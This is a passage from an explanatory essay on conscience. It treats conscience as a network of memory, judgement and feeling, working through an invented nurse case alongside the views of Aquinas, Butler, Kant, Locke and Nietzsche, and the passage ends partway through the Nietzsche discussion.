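# Conscience as a network of memory, imagination and judgement

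## What conscience is and what it means to call it a network

Conscience is a person's capacity to judge their own past, present or planned acts by moral standards they accept, and to feel the force of that judgement. Religious and philosophical writers have pictured it as an inner voice, a witness, a judge or a court. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, saw it as parental authority that the child internalises and then turns on itself. Most of these pictures suggest that conscience is a single thing with a single function. Mantzanas (2020), in *The Concept of Moral Conscience in Ancient Greek Philosophy*, asks whether conscience exists by itself or is a synthesis of several mental phenomena.

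"The network model" is a label for a family of accounts that describe conscience as memory, imagination, judgement and feeling working together, using standards that a person learns largely from their culture and its groups. It is not the name of any single author's theory.

An invented case illustrates what such an account has to explain. Last year, on a busy night shift, a nurse saw a more senior colleague misplace a decimal point while calculating a drug dose, and she said nothing. The overdose harmed the patient. Today she sees a similar error on another patient's chart, before anyone has given the drug. She remembers the first patient, imagines what could happen in the next hour, thinks that a nurse in her position ought to speak, and feels sick about having kept quiet before. In ordinary English, people would attribute all of this to her conscience.

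### Where the word comes from

The English word "conscience" comes from the Latin *conscientia*, which joins *con-* ("with") to *scientia* ("knowledge"). Alberto Giubilini, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience*, points out that the literal meaning does not specify what kind of knowledge is shared or with whom. Traditionally, it is moral knowledge that a person shares with herself.

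In the earliest Latin texts, the other party was a second person. *Cartesian Conscientia* (Hennig, 2007) explains that someone was *conscius* if she shared knowledge with somebody else, and that the noun *conscius* meant a witness who knew about a crime because she had been involved in it. People often assume that such a witness supports the deed, and in medieval law *conscientia* could mean tacit approval. Monks, for example, needed the *conscientia* of their superiors to leave a monastery. The nurse was *conscia* of last year's error in this sense, because she knew about it from being there and her silence looked like consent.

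Greek writers had already placed the witness inside the person. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's review of Richard Sorabji's history of conscience, *Moral Conscience through the Ages* (2015), the Greek verb *suneidenai* implied a divided person, with one part keeping a moral defect secret and the other revealing it. Times Higher Education's review of the book quotes Sorabji's description of the original concept as "sharing knowledge with oneself of a defect". The Stoic philosopher Seneca, writing in Latin, asked what use it was to have no witness when you had your own *conscientia*. Hennig credits Augustine with making the word thoroughly private some centuries later.

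The word "consciousness" separated from "conscience" much later. According to Larry Jorgensen's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010), philosophers of that century, writing mostly in Latin and French, had a single word for both moral conscience and awareness of one's own mind. English writers took up "consciousness" for the new psychological idea, and German writers coined *Bewusstsein* for it in the early eighteenth century, alongside the older *Gewissen* for conscience. John Locke defined consciousness without reference to morality, as "the perception of what passes in a Man's own mind" (quoted in Open University teaching material). In this sense, the nurse could be conscious of every detail of last year's shift and of her own thoughts during it without judging herself.

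Not every bad feeling about a past act is a matter of conscience in the sense defined above. The classicist V. A. Rodgers distinguishes fear of sanctions, perhaps with some annoyance at one's own stupidity, from the awareness of having knowingly broken standards one accepts. People call both "a guilty conscience". If the nurse worries only that the hospital will find out, her fear is not a matter of conscience.

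### Four functions

Giubilini sorts the many theories of conscience by which of four functions they give it, though the functions can overlap. Self-assessment is the closest to the word's older meaning. The nurse assesses herself when she goes back over the shift and finds herself at fault. Immanuel Kant's image of an inner court belongs here, and so does Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined, informed and unbiased onlooker whose view one takes when judging oneself. Cicero and Seneca also wrote of the pleasure of judging one's own conduct good, although most later writers have had guilt, shame and fear in mind.

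Many writers have also treated conscience as a source of moral knowledge, but they disagree about how direct a source it is. In much Christian thought, a person finds within herself a law that God has put there. Thomas Aquinas held that conscience applies such principles to cases and can go wrong in doing so. In the secular version, a person finds the norms of her upbringing, so in both versions the content comes from outside her. Jean-Jacques Rousseau instead saw conscience as an innate principle of justice, which a good education could free from the prejudices of society.

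Sincerity does not turn a conviction into knowledge, though. *Conscience*, a textbook chapter from Open Book Publishers, describes a tyrant who sincerely believes that she must kill the mentally ill for her country's good. Her conscience guides her but gives her no moral knowledge. A sincere but morally mistaken verdict is traditionally called an erroneous conscience. A gentler example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty for helping a slave to escape.

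Conscience as motivation is the sense of duty that gets a person to act. The ethicist James Childress, whom Giubilini cites, says that part of the motive is the wish to avoid self-imposed punishment. This looks circular, because the nurse would feel guilty only if she already had a sense of duty, yet on this account her sense of duty motivates her through the prospect of guilt. Giubilini thinks the circularity can be avoided if people either acquire the original sense of duty through upbringing or are born with it, as Kant believed.

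The remaining function concerns identity. Some philosophers use "conscience" for the commitments that a person regards as making her who she is, which she might express by saying "I couldn't live with myself". Conscientious objectors appeal to this idea when they ask for legal exemptions. Giubilini also cites Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2015), who found that people are more likely to say that someone is no longer the same person after losing their moral character than after losing their memory. This finding concerns how people judge the identity of others, so it is only indirect evidence about what conscience is.

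None of the four functions determines what a conscience will approve. Giubilini compares conscience to an empty box. One doctor may refuse to perform abortions on grounds of conscience while another performs them on the same grounds, so calling a belief conscientious does not justify it on its own. Giubilini concludes that there is no single notion of conscience.

This variety of functions doesn't yet support the network model, because the model is about what performs the functions, and a single faculty might perform several. Rousseau's innate principle, for example, both shows people what is right and, through a love of the good, moves them to do it.

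### Moral judgement and practical wisdom

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, one's own or someone else's, is right or wrong. The nurse may judge that her colleague was careless, but her conscience concerns her own silence. According to *The Balanced View of the Value of Conscience* (McConnell and Savulescu, 2023), most contemporary accounts agree that conscience concerns what one has done, is doing or is about to do, and that its warnings come unbidden and are hard to switch off. People have more control over their moral judgement, and can use it to find an act good as well as bad.

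A person's moral judgement can conflict with their feelings of guilt. McConnell and Savulescu borrow an example from the philosopher Carolyn McLeod, in which a wife has concluded after long thought that wives do not owe their husbands dinner, but still feels guilty on the evenings she doesn't cook it.

Although conscience is restricted to one's own acts, a nurse who thinks it was wrong of her to keep quiet will normally think it wrong of other nurses too; she just cannot feel their remorse. A more serious difficulty for the network model is that McConnell and Savulescu place reflective judgement outside conscience, whereas the model includes it. On their account, judgement supplies the content of conscience, and conscience then makes that content somewhat resistant to change, which they think is useful when a person is tired or is talking herself into something. Part of this disagreement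 is only about how to classify judgement, but a defender of the model still has to explain the resistance, presumably as a conflict between what the person now concludes and what she has long since learned to feel.

Practical wisdom, a term that goes back to Aristotle, is skill in working out how to act well in particular circumstances. The nurse's conscience may make her certain that she must not stay silent again, but she needs practical wisdom, including tact, timing and knowledge of the ward, to decide whether to stop her colleague at the bedside, ring the pharmacist or fetch the doctor in charge. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee treats practical wisdom as part of conscience, which seems too demanding for the ordinary notion. Someone who refuses to take part in torture is acting on conscience even if she argues for her refusal badly and doesn't know what to do next.

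### Four meanings of "network"

A network is a set of items with links between them, and writers on morality have used the word for at least four kinds of item. In the sense that matters most here, the items are mental capacities, and two are linked when one uses what the other provides. When the nurse imagines today's patient coming to harm, she draws on her memory of last year's patient. What she imagines then stirs her feelings and may change her view of how urgent it is to speak.

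In a second sense, the items in the network are beliefs. Peter Levine, in *morality as a network (revisited)*, treats each of a person's moral ideas as a node, from "Do not kill human beings" to his own fondness for the university that employs him. Two ideas can be linked because one entails, causes or resembles the other or makes it more likely, or because they are incompatible but both worth keeping. The nurse might believe that patients come first and that one should not shame a colleague in public, and her network would show the tension between these beliefs.

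Levine explains in *is a network a good representation of a person's moral worldview?* that people draw such a map by listing ideas they endorse and then marking the pairs they consider closely related. They get the diagram back, explain it to others, and revise it as they talk. Levine thinks a tree-like order is overrated, though philosophers have tended to want one, with a few abstract principles at the root and everything else following from them. He remarks in *envisioning morality as a network* that a moral monster could have a perfectly consistent network. He would rather know how many ideas a person has, how densely they connect, which ones have the most links, and whether the person has noticed the conflicts.

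There is some evidence for these maps, but not much. When Levine wrote *10 theses about ethics, in network terms*, he had mapped the ideas of several dozen students and colleagues, each of whom joined all their ideas into one network. He concedes there that such mapping would be beside the point if people judge from unconscious assumptions and invent their reasons afterwards. For *Mapping Ideologies as Networks of Ideas* (2022), he asked 93 American progressives how their political opinions bore on one another, and features of their networks predicted how they rated five prominent politicians. So the links that people report seem related to other things they think, at least in politics and in this unrepresentative sample.

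Other researchers derive the links statistically from survey answers. Turner-Zwinkels, Johnson and colleagues did this in *Conservatives moral foundations are more densely connected than liberals' moral foundations*, using three datasets of 854, 679 and 2,572 people from the United States and New Zealand.

A belief map is a good way to describe the standards a person judges by, but it leaves out most of the rest of conscience, including memory. Two nurses could draw identical maps even if one is still haunted by a patient from last year and the other barely remembers the shift.

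Neuroscientists use "network" for brain regions that are active together or physically connected. In a talk at Indiana University, Galvin and Gaffney (2009) reviewed eight years of brain-imaging research on tasks that researchers had proposed as stand-ins for moral functions, and they called the brain activity only a "putative" correlate. The field has advanced since then, but it will always face the difficulty that a capacity may depend on many regions, each of which may serve many capacities. Listing the regions involved therefore doesn't identify the parts of conscience.

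Finally, a network can consist of people. In *An Association as a Belief Network and Social Network*, Levine drew a social map and a belief map of one Rotary Club in the American Midwest. Of the 132 members he contacted, 32 answered every question. They named up to five fellow members who influenced them most, and said which of 30 statements they strongly agreed with and which of those were reasons for others. Seventeen people named the same member as an influence. The sharpest disagreement, over whether the city was thriving, did not divide the club into camps on either map. *Networks of beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2025) has since proposed a general theory that connects the beliefs in individual minds with the social networks around them. The people in the nurse's network are her colleagues, teachers and family. Many of her standards come from them, but they are not parts of her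 conscience.

From here on, "network" means cooperating capacities unless the text specifies beliefs, brain regions or people.

### The network model as four claims

Almost any mental phenomenon involves several capacities, so the network model of conscience has to be more specific than that. It consists of four claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

1. Conscience consists of several capacities, each of which also does other work, and has no special organ of its own. In psychoanalysis, *A new conceptualization of the conscience* (2018) takes a similar line, recasting Freud's superego in terms of systems for attachment, for regulating emotion and for understanding minds. Evidence of one dedicated moral faculty that delivered verdicts without help from memory or imagination would count against the claim.

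2. The same capacities judge past, present and future acts. When the nurse condemns last year's silence and when she recoils from staying silent today, she is using the same equipment. Most definitions of conscience cover both cases, but a definition cannot settle this. If people could lose all remorse for what they had done and keep every scruple about what they were going to do, with no part in common, backward-looking and forward-looking conscience would be two things under one name.

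3. The standards come largely from culture and groups. Levine puts it strongly: people begin with the moral ideas that their community teaches them, and deserve neither blame nor praise for the content. Rousseau's innate principle is the obvious rival. "Largely" leaves room for some inborn contribution and for people who come to reject what they learned, and how much room is a question for evidence.

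4. Damage to one part impairs conscience in a particular way. If the nurse lost all memory of last year's shift, she should still be able to see that today's error calls for action, but without the remorse that makes it so pressing. If she kept the memory and lost the capacity for guilt, she should be able to give a correct account of what she did wrong and be little troubled by it. Should every kind of damage turn out to weaken conscience in the same general way, there would be little reason to speak of parts.

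## Judgement: applying moral principles to one's own acts

The nurse can remember last year's shift and picture today's patient coming to harm without yet concluding what she ought to do. She needs judgement to reach that conclusion. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century Dominican theologian, described step by step how people make such judgements, and he denied that they need a special faculty to do so. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether conscience be a power?*, available online from CCEL, he argues that conscience is the act of applying what one knows to something one does. One of his reasons is that people can lay aside their conscience but not a power of the soul.

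Aquinas had argued the point at greater length in an earlier work, *De Veritate* ("On Truth"), whose chapter on conscience appears in English as isidore.co's *Question Seventeen*. There he compares the word "conscience" with the word "use". People use things through many different abilities, so nobody supposes there is a separate power of using. In the same way, a person can apply any knowledge to her own acts without a separate power of conscience. Aquinas also accepts the argument that someone who knows that all mules are sterile, and sees that this animal is a mule, needs no further skill to know that it is sterile. One objection is that a sleeping person still has a conscience although she isn't judging anything. Aquinas replies that she still has the knowledge from which acts of conscience come.

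Aquinas's view is close to the network model's claim that conscience has no organ of its own, but he places moral judgement itself in a single power, the intellect.

### Synderesis

A person must already have moral knowledge to apply it. Medieval writers used the word "synderesis" for the standing grasp of the first principles of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Conscience* traces the word to Jerome's commentary on Ezekiel's vision of creatures with four faces. Jerome reports an interpretation in which the man, the lion and the ox stand for Plato's three parts of the soul (reason, spirit and appetite) and the eagle stands for a "spark of conscience" that survived even in Cain. Most scholars now think that "synderesis" is a corruption of *syneidesis*, the ordinary Greek word for conscience. But Jerome also wrote that some people lose their conscience,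 while the spark never goes out, so later theologians concluded that the two words named different things.

Bonaventure, a Franciscan contemporary of Aquinas, assigned the knowledge of first principles to conscience and described synderesis as a natural bent of the will towards the good. Aquinas disagreed and placed both in the intellect. In CCEL's *Whether synderesis is a special power of the soul*, he argues by analogy with theoretical reasoning. Proofs have to start from something that people grasp without proof, such as that a whole is greater than its part. Reasoning about what to do must also start somewhere, so nature must have given people practical first principles as well. For Aquinas, synderesis is the habit of grasping these principles, and he says it "murmurs" at evil.

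The principles he has in mind are very general, such as "do good and avoid evil". Hardly anyone would deny them, but they settle very little. More specific principles are easier to dispute. Philip the Chancellor, who wrote the first treatise on the subject some decades earlier, gave as an example of a supposedly unerring principle that anyone who falsely claims to be the Son of God should be put to death. Philip thought that those who condemned Christ were wrong only in believing his claim was false. Most modern readers will think the principle itself is the worse mistake.

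Aquinas held that nothing can erase the most general precepts from the human heart, but that "vicious customs and corrupt habits" can erase more detailed ones, such as the precept against adultery. So even on his account, much of what a person uses to judge her acts depends on her upbringing. His view fits the network model's claim about culture better than his talk of innate principles suggests.

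### The nurse's practical syllogism

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, and in a practical syllogism the conclusion concerns what to do. Aquinas's example begins with the principle that I must do nothing that God's law forbids. The man in the example then judges that God's law forbids him to sleep with this woman, and he concludes that he must abstain. The nurse's reasoning has the same form:

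- **Principle**, from synderesis: I must do evil to no one.
- **Description of the act**: keeping quiet about this dose would do evil to this patient.
- **Conclusion**, the act of conscience: I must not keep quiet about this dose.

Aquinas thinks that error can enter through the description of the act but not through the principle. The description, he says, comes either from higher reason, which considers divine law, or from lower reason, which considers human affairs. His examples are heretics who believe that God forbids oaths, an error of higher reason, and people who are wrong about what civil law counts as just, an error of lower reason.

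The nurse's description combines several judgements, any of which could be false. She may have misread the chart, or the dose may be unusual but harmless. She may also wonder whether saying nothing counts as *doing* evil to the patient, since somebody else worked out the dose. That is a moral question, and she has to answer it before the principle applies to her case. Two nurses could agree completely about the principle and the chart and still answer it differently.

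A person can also reason badly from true premises. The nurse, in a hurry, might conclude that she has done enough by mentioning the dose to somebody, even if that person can't do anything about it. Aquinas thinks the only verdicts that can't be mistaken are those that repeat a first principle about a particular case and need no further information. He thinks nobody sincerely concludes that some evil ought to be done.

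Even if her syllogism is sound, the nurse may conclude that she must speak and then fail to do so. In isidore.co's translation, Aquinas distinguishes the judgement of conscience, which is only knowledge, from the judgement of choice, in which a person applies that knowledge to her desires. A man may judge that it would be wrong to sleep with a certain woman, then do it anyway because he is drawn by the pleasure. Aquinas says this man errs in choice and not in conscience.

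For the nurse, the temptation would more likely be fear of a senior colleague. If she saw last year that she ought to speak but was too frightened to, she acted against her conscience. If she never reached that conclusion, her judgement was at fault. Her remorse today might feel the same in both cases, but to do better she would need more courage in the first and more attention in the second.

### Judging before and after the act

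Aquinas assigns conscience three tasks, each a way of applying knowledge to one's own acts. Conscience *witnesses* when a person recognises that she has or hasn't done something, as when the nurse admits to herself that she saw last year's error and said nothing. It *incites* or *binds* when a person judges that she should or shouldn't do something, as when the nurse concludes that she must speak today. It *accuses*, *torments* or *excuses* when a person judges that she did something badly or well, as when the nurse finds last year's silence wrong.

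*De Veritate* adds that a person needs memory to witness a past act and her senses to witness what she is doing now. To decide what to do or examine a past act, she applies synderesis together with whatever else she knows. Deciding resembles discovery, because she reasons from principles to a conclusion, while examining a past act resembles checking a result, because she traces what she did back to the principles. Aquinas says that people use the same habits of mind for both. The network model makes the same claim about forward-looking and backward-looking conscience, and Aquinas's comparison helps explain why the two can seem so different. He bases his account on analysis and on how people ordinarily talk about conscience, though, so it is not evidence about whether a person could lose one and keep the other.

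Witnessing fits Aquinas's definition least well. *Medieval Theories of Conscience* questions how merely being aware of an act could be a way of applying knowledge to conduct. One of his examples, the remark by Joseph's brothers in Genesis that they cannot tell who put the money in their bags, involves no moral judgement. But he had good reason to include witnessing. If the nurse misremembered last year's shift and believed that she had spoken up, she would excuse herself even though her principles and logic were sound.

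### Memory and foresight as parts of prudence

Aquinas comes closer to describing a network in his account of "prudence", his word for practical wisdom. New Advent's *Question 48. The parts of prudence* lists its eight "integral" parts: memory, understanding, docility, shrewdness, reasoning, foresight, circumspection and caution. Aquinas compares them to the walls, roof and foundations of a house. According to the notes in *Treatise on Prudence*, a complete act of prudence requires all eight.

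In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), Aquinas argues that prudence requires memory because practical matters follow no exact laws. People have to learn from experience what happens in most cases, and experience is built up from many memories. To the objection that memory concerns the past while prudence concerns the future, he replies that people have to reason about the future from the past. He calls foresight the principal part of prudence because the other parts all serve to direct some present act towards a distant end.

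Docility is a readiness to learn from others, especially from older people, since nobody has time to consider every kind of case for herself. Circumspection is attention to circumstances. Aquinas says that showing someone signs of love is normally a good way to win their love, but not if they suspect flattery. The nurse would need circumspection to judge how her senior colleague will take a correction in front of a patient.

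New Advent's text also includes the objection that memory, reasoning and docility are useful for every kind of knowledge, so there is no reason to call them parts of prudence. A critic might make the same objection to any network model. Aquinas answers that they count as parts of prudence insofar as they are connected with matters of prudence, and a defender of the network model can answer in the same way.

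Aquinas therefore already had an integrated view in the thirteenth century, but of prudence rather than conscience. Prudence is a virtue whose chief act is to command, whereas conscience is a judgement, which may be mistaken and which a person may ignore. Since people use both to apply general principles to particular acts, it seems reasonable to treat the eight parts of prudence as what people draw on when their conscience works well, but this goes beyond what Aquinas says. None of the eight parts is a feeling, and the memory he includes is mainly a stock of past cases, whereas the nurse's remorse depends on the memory of one particular night.

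### Butler on authority and strength

Why should Aquinas's man, who judges rightly and chooses wrongly, have followed his judgement if his desire was stronger? Joseph Butler, an English clergyman whose sermons on the subject date from 1726, tried to answer this without appealing to revelation. In *Sermon II. Upon the Natural Supremacy of Conscience*, he imagines an opponent who says that people, like animals, follow their nature when they act on whichever impulse is strongest. On this view, the ambitious and the dissolute follow their nature as much as the virtuous do, and nobody can blame them.

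Butler begins his reply with self-love, by which he means a cool concern for one's own good. An animal that takes the bait and dies in the trap acts according to its nature. A man who foresees the same ruin and takes the bait anyway, for a moment's pleasure, acts unnaturally. His act cannot be unnatural because he resisted his strongest desire, since he followed it. Nor can it be unnatural merely because he went against part of his nature, since refusing the bait would also have gone against part of it, his appetite. Butler infers that self-love is superior in kind to appetite, however weak it is at the time.

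He then says the same of conscience, his "principle of reflection", by which a person surveys her own heart, temper and actions and approves or condemns them, whether or not she set out to. Butler calls it usurpation when appetite wins, as when force overcomes lawful authority in a state. He writes of conscience, "had it power, as it has manifest authority, it would absolutely govern the world". He considers it absurd that murdering one's father could suit human nature as well as caring for him, as it would if impulses differed only in strength and the motive to murder was the strongest at the time.

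The argument about self-love is persuasive, because a man who ruins himself for a moment's pleasure has failed by his own standards. Butler's extension of it to conscience is less secure. He holds that nobody can form the idea of conscience without including judgement and direction in it. But even if our idea of conscience includes authority, conscience may not be entitled to that authority. Huckleberry Finn, for example, takes his guilt about helping a slave escape to have such authority.

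Another problem is how to rank conscience against self-love. Butler, in *Sermon III. Upon the Natural Supremacy of Conscience*, names both as the chief principles of human nature and says that an act which violates either is unsuitable to that nature. If the two conflicted, every option would be unnatural. He avoids this by holding that duty and interest mostly coincide in this life, and completely coincide once the next life is taken into account. Readers who don't share that belief need some other way to rank the two principles.

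The third sermon is useful to the network model in one respect, because Butler compares human nature to a tree or a machine, which nobody can understand without knowing how the parts relate to one another. For him, however, the most important relation is the subordination of every other part to one supervising faculty. John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal, likewise described conscience as both a judgement of reason and a "magisterial dictate", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. A defender of the network model has to explain how several capacities working together could produce a verdict that a person treats as overriding her desires rather than as one more influence among them.

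### Kant's inner court

Immanuel Kant compared this authority to that of a court. An excerpt from his lectures of about 1780, headed *The inner judicial proceeding of conscience may be aptly compared*, describes an accuser, an advocate and a judge, all within one person. The advocate, self-love, offers excuses, which the accuser tries to rebut. The trial has to take place within the person because, according to lecture notes discussed in *Kant's Conception of Conscience*, it examines "inner actions" that no outside judge can know.

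A court seems unfair if the accused is also the judge. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that a person must therefore think of someone other than himself as the judge of his actions. Adam Smith's impartial spectator serves a similar purpose.

Kant gives the court of conscience a narrow role, because people must already know what is good before it can judge. Kahn (2015), in *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, explains that they use their understanding to work out whether an act such as making a false promise is generally wrong, and practical reason to decide whether a particular false promise is permissible. Thomas Hill thinks the court also carries out a sentence, but Kahn agrees with Allen Wood that it only declares that a person deserves punishment. Acquittal brings relief but no reward, although Kant once spoke in his lectures of an "inner joy" at good actions.

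Kant also says that "an erring conscience is an absurdity". In the same passage he admits that he can be mistaken about whether something is a duty, but says he cannot be mistaken about whether he has submitted the matter to his practical reason for judgement. In an essay of 1791 he puts it slightly differently, saying that he cannot be wrong about whether he really believes he is right or is only pretending to.

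Suppose the nurse concludes that she must speak, but the dose was correct. Kant would say that she misjudged the dose but that her conscience did not err, because she was right that she had considered the matter and reached that conclusion. Kahn therefore reads Kant's claim as being about a single function of conscience, with no bearing on how people come to know right from wrong.

Knappik and Mayr (2019), in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity*, argue that Kant changed his mind around 1790. In earlier lectures he had accepted that conscience can err. Afterwards, on their reading, he held that conscience judges only a person's own moral judgements and deliberation, and never her acts directly. Most commentators think the later Kant held that conscience judges both, and in some passages from 1797 he does seem to say that it judges acts. Knappik and Mayr reply that such a conscience could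 not be infallible, because people misremember and deceive themselves about what they did and what they thought about it. *Kant und das fehlbare Gewissen* goes further and concludes that Kant shows a different function of practical reason to be infallible, so conscience itself can still err.

Even the narrow claim has a problem. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant says that in conscience a person judges whether she has examined her act "with all diligence". The nurse plausibly cannot be wrong about whether she is now judging that she ought to speak, but she probably can be wrong about how carefully she considered it, since a glance can seem like a thorough check at the end of a night shift. Knappik and Mayr think that one version of the infallibility claim can be defended, but that Kant's own version is too broad.

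The philosopher Owen Ware explains that Kant denied people can be certain of their own character by introspection and thought them prone to self-deception. Kahn argues that this is consistent with Kant's account of conscience, because Kant's doubts concern motives, and a person can know that her act accords with duty without knowing whether she did it from duty. This answer works best for present acts, because the nurse has to rely on her memory to know whether she even considered speaking last year.

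### Must one follow a mistaken conscience?

Suppose a second nurse trained on a ward where juniors never questioned their seniors, and she sincerely believes that questioning them is wrong. When she notices the same misplaced decimal point, she judges in conscience that she must not speak up.

Aquinas, in *Summa Theologiae* 1-2, q. 19, aa. 5-6, holds that it is always wrong to act against one's conscience, even a mistaken one, because people choose things as their reason presents them. If the second nurse speaks up while believing that speaking is wrong, she chooses what she takes to be evil, even though she saves the patient. Aquinas accepts that even believing in Christ would be wrong for someone who thought it bad to do so.

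Some of Aquinas's contemporaries thought that a mistaken conscience binds only in morally neutral matters, such as whether to pick up a leaf from the ground. Aquinas replied that his argument about choice applies to every kind of act. Another objection was that a lower authority cannot overrule a higher one, so a mistaken conscience cannot bind anyone against God's law, just as a proconsul cannot bind anyone against the emperor. Aquinas answered that a man who believes the proconsul's order is the emperor's defies the emperor by ignoring it. Bonaventure, by contrast, thought that a conscience contrary to God's law binds a person only to correct it.

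Aquinas uses "bind" in a limited sense. A person does wrong by disobeying her conscience, but it doesn't follow that she does right by obeying it. If her conscience is mistaken, whether she can be blamed for obeying it depends on how the mistake arose. Aquinas excuses her if she was ignorant of some fact, and not through negligence, as when a man sleeps with a woman he takes to be his wife. He does not excuse her if she wanted to remain ignorant or neglected to find out what she ought to have known. This includes ignorance of God's law, which he thinks everyone has a duty to know. A nurse who kept quiet because a misprinted chart made the dose look correct would therefore be blameless. The second nurse probably would not be, since her mistake concerns what she owes to a patient.

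She seems trapped, because she does wrong whether she speaks or keeps quiet, yet Augustine had said that nobody sins in what they cannot avoid. Aquinas considers this objection in both works and replies that she can escape by giving up the mistaken belief. He compares her to a man who has a duty to give alms but wants to do it out of vanity. If the man gives, he acts from a bad motive, and if he doesn't, he neglects his duty, but he can always drop the motive.

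The reply shows that Aquinas's view is consistent, because the trap lasts only as long as the mistake does. It is less helpful as advice. A vain man may notice his vanity, but the second nurse cannot find her mistake by looking inwards. Aquinas says in *De Veritate* that people hold on to a mistaken conscience because they believe it is correct. She also has only minutes before someone gives the drug. If she could have learned better earlier and didn't bother, it makes sense to blame her for that. If she never had the chance, Aquinas ought to excuse her, but his rule about ignorance of God's law prevents him. That rule is hard to reconcile with his admission that bad customs can erase the detailed precepts of morality from people's hearts.

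Huckleberry Finn is a hard case for Aquinas. Huck believes helping Jim escape is wrong, so on Aquinas's account he does wrong by helping. Most readers think he acts well, and the network model offers a way to agree with them. If feeling is part of conscience, then Huck's sympathy for Jim belongs to his conscience as much as the principles he grew up with, and he is not simply acting against it.

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham was more generous than Aquinas to people who make blameless mistakes. *Medieval Theories of Conscience* gives the example of a man who gives money to someone who appears to be a desperate beggar but is really a rich man in disguise. Ockham says the giver acts virtuously, whereas Aquinas would only have excused him. Ockham thinks the giver deserves more than an excuse because refusing would have been a sin. But this giver is mistaken about a fact, so the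 example doesn't help the second nurse unless moral ignorance can also be blameless.

Kant's position suggests that it can be. He writes that once a person is aware of having followed conscience, nothing more can be required of him "as far as guilt or innocence is concerned". Taken at face value, this means the second nurse is innocent if she seriously examined whether she should stay silent, and guilty if she never asked. But Kant sets a demanding standard for that examination. According to his lectures, nobody may take an act to be right unless they can rule out that it is wrong. Kahn objects that people who followed this rule would find it very hard to get anything done.

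Butler thought that almost any fair-minded person who asked whether an act was right would answer correctly. He allowed that superstition might be an exception, but he refused to excuse partiality to oneself. Someone who considers her own conduct fair but would call the same conduct unjust in another person is being dishonest. Even in the few minutes she has, the second nurse could therefore ask herself what she would think of a colleague who saw the error and said nothing.

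## Memory: how a past act is kept, recalled or lost

Butler's advice to judge oneself as one would judge a colleague works for a past act only if a person knows what she did. The nurse can condemn her silence last year because she remembers that night. If she had lost all memory of it, she would have nothing to apply her principles to, however strict they were.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the moral knowledge people share with themselves may be knowledge of their own conduct or of moral standards. People keep these two kinds of knowledge in different ways. When the nurse recalls the figures on the chart and her walk to the next bed, she uses episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life. Her knowledge that a misplaced decimal point can multiply a dose by ten belongs to semantic memory, general knowledge that she can have without recalling when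 she learned it. She probably holds most of her moral principles in semantic memory too.

After that shift, she may also have promised herself that she would speak up next time. Such a commitment is harder to classify, because she might clearly remember making it but no longer feel bound by it, or feel bound by it without remembering when she made it. Philosophers who tie conscience to memory have usually considered only one of these kinds of memory, so they disagree less than they seem to.

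### Locke on remembering an act and answering for it

In a chapter added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke argues that consciousness makes someone the same person over time, not having the same body or soul. A person's identity extends as far back as her consciousness of past acts and thoughts. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, Locke says, the person in that body would be the prince and would be accountable only for what the prince had done. He calls "person" a forensic term, meaning that people use it to assign actions and their merit. Scholars still disagree about whether he simply meant memory by "consciousness", but for past acts he seems to have meant something close to episodic memory, in which a person recalls the act from the inside as her own.

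On Locke's view, a person should not have to answer for an act they cannot be conscious of. He asks how punishing a man for what he did in a previous life, of which he could have no awareness, would differ from creating him miserable.

The obvious objection is that a man who kills someone while drunk and remembers nothing the next day still seems guilty, and courts treat him as guilty. Locke replies that courts can prove what the man did, but he cannot prove that he has no consciousness of it. He adds that on Judgement Day, when nobody can hide anything, no one will have to answer for what he knows nothing of, and each will receive his sentence with "his conscience accusing or excusing him". Locke's friend William Molyneux thought courts had a better reason to punish the drunkard, namely that getting drunk was itself his fault.

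Molyneux's reason does not cover a man who commits the crime sober and then drinks until he has forgotten it. If people had to remember an act to be answerable for it, this man could make himself innocent by drinking. Thomas Reid raised a different difficulty in 1785. He imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging and the general remembers capturing the standard, but the general has forgotten the flogging. Locke's account then implies that the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer the same person as the boy, but that the general is not the same person as the boy. Later followers of Locke repaired the theory by counting overlapping chains of memories, which makes the general the same person as the boy. But this also makes him answerable for robbing the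 orchard even though he no longer remembers it, so being answerable for an act no longer depends on remembering it.

The link to memory is more plausible for conscience than for responsibility. If the nurse forgot last year's shift, she would still be answerable for it, but she could not accuse herself of it unless she found out what she had done. If the hospital showed her an old report with her initials on it, she would know that she had kept quiet, much as she knows where she was born. She could then judge that she had acted badly, apologise and resolve to do better. So self-judgement requires some record of the act, but not necessarily an episodic memory. It is less clear whether she would feel the same remorse as if she remembered the act. Charles Darwin made remorse depend on recalling the act after the impulse behind it has faded.

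### Nietzsche on the animal that can promise

Friedrich Nietzsche is mainly concerned with the memory of commitments. The second essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) begins with the puzzle of how nature could have bred an animal able to make promises. Nietzsche finds this puzzling because he regards forgetting as an active and healthy power that, like a doorkeeper, keeps the mind free for new things. A person who promises must suspend this power in certain cases and go on willing what she once willed, whatever happens in between. Nietzsche calls this a "memory of the will". It also requires her to think ahead, tell causes from accidents, and have become regular enough in her behaviour to vouch for what she will do.

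Nietzsche argues that pain gave people the memory they need to keep promises. He writes that "only that which never ceases to hurt stays in the memory". He lists old German punishments, such as stoning, breaking on the wheel and boiling in oil, and says that seeing them helped people finally remember five or six "I will not"s. In his account, this long process ends with the "sovereign individual", who can keep a promise despite misfortune. This person's sense of responsibility has become an instinct, which he calls his conscience.

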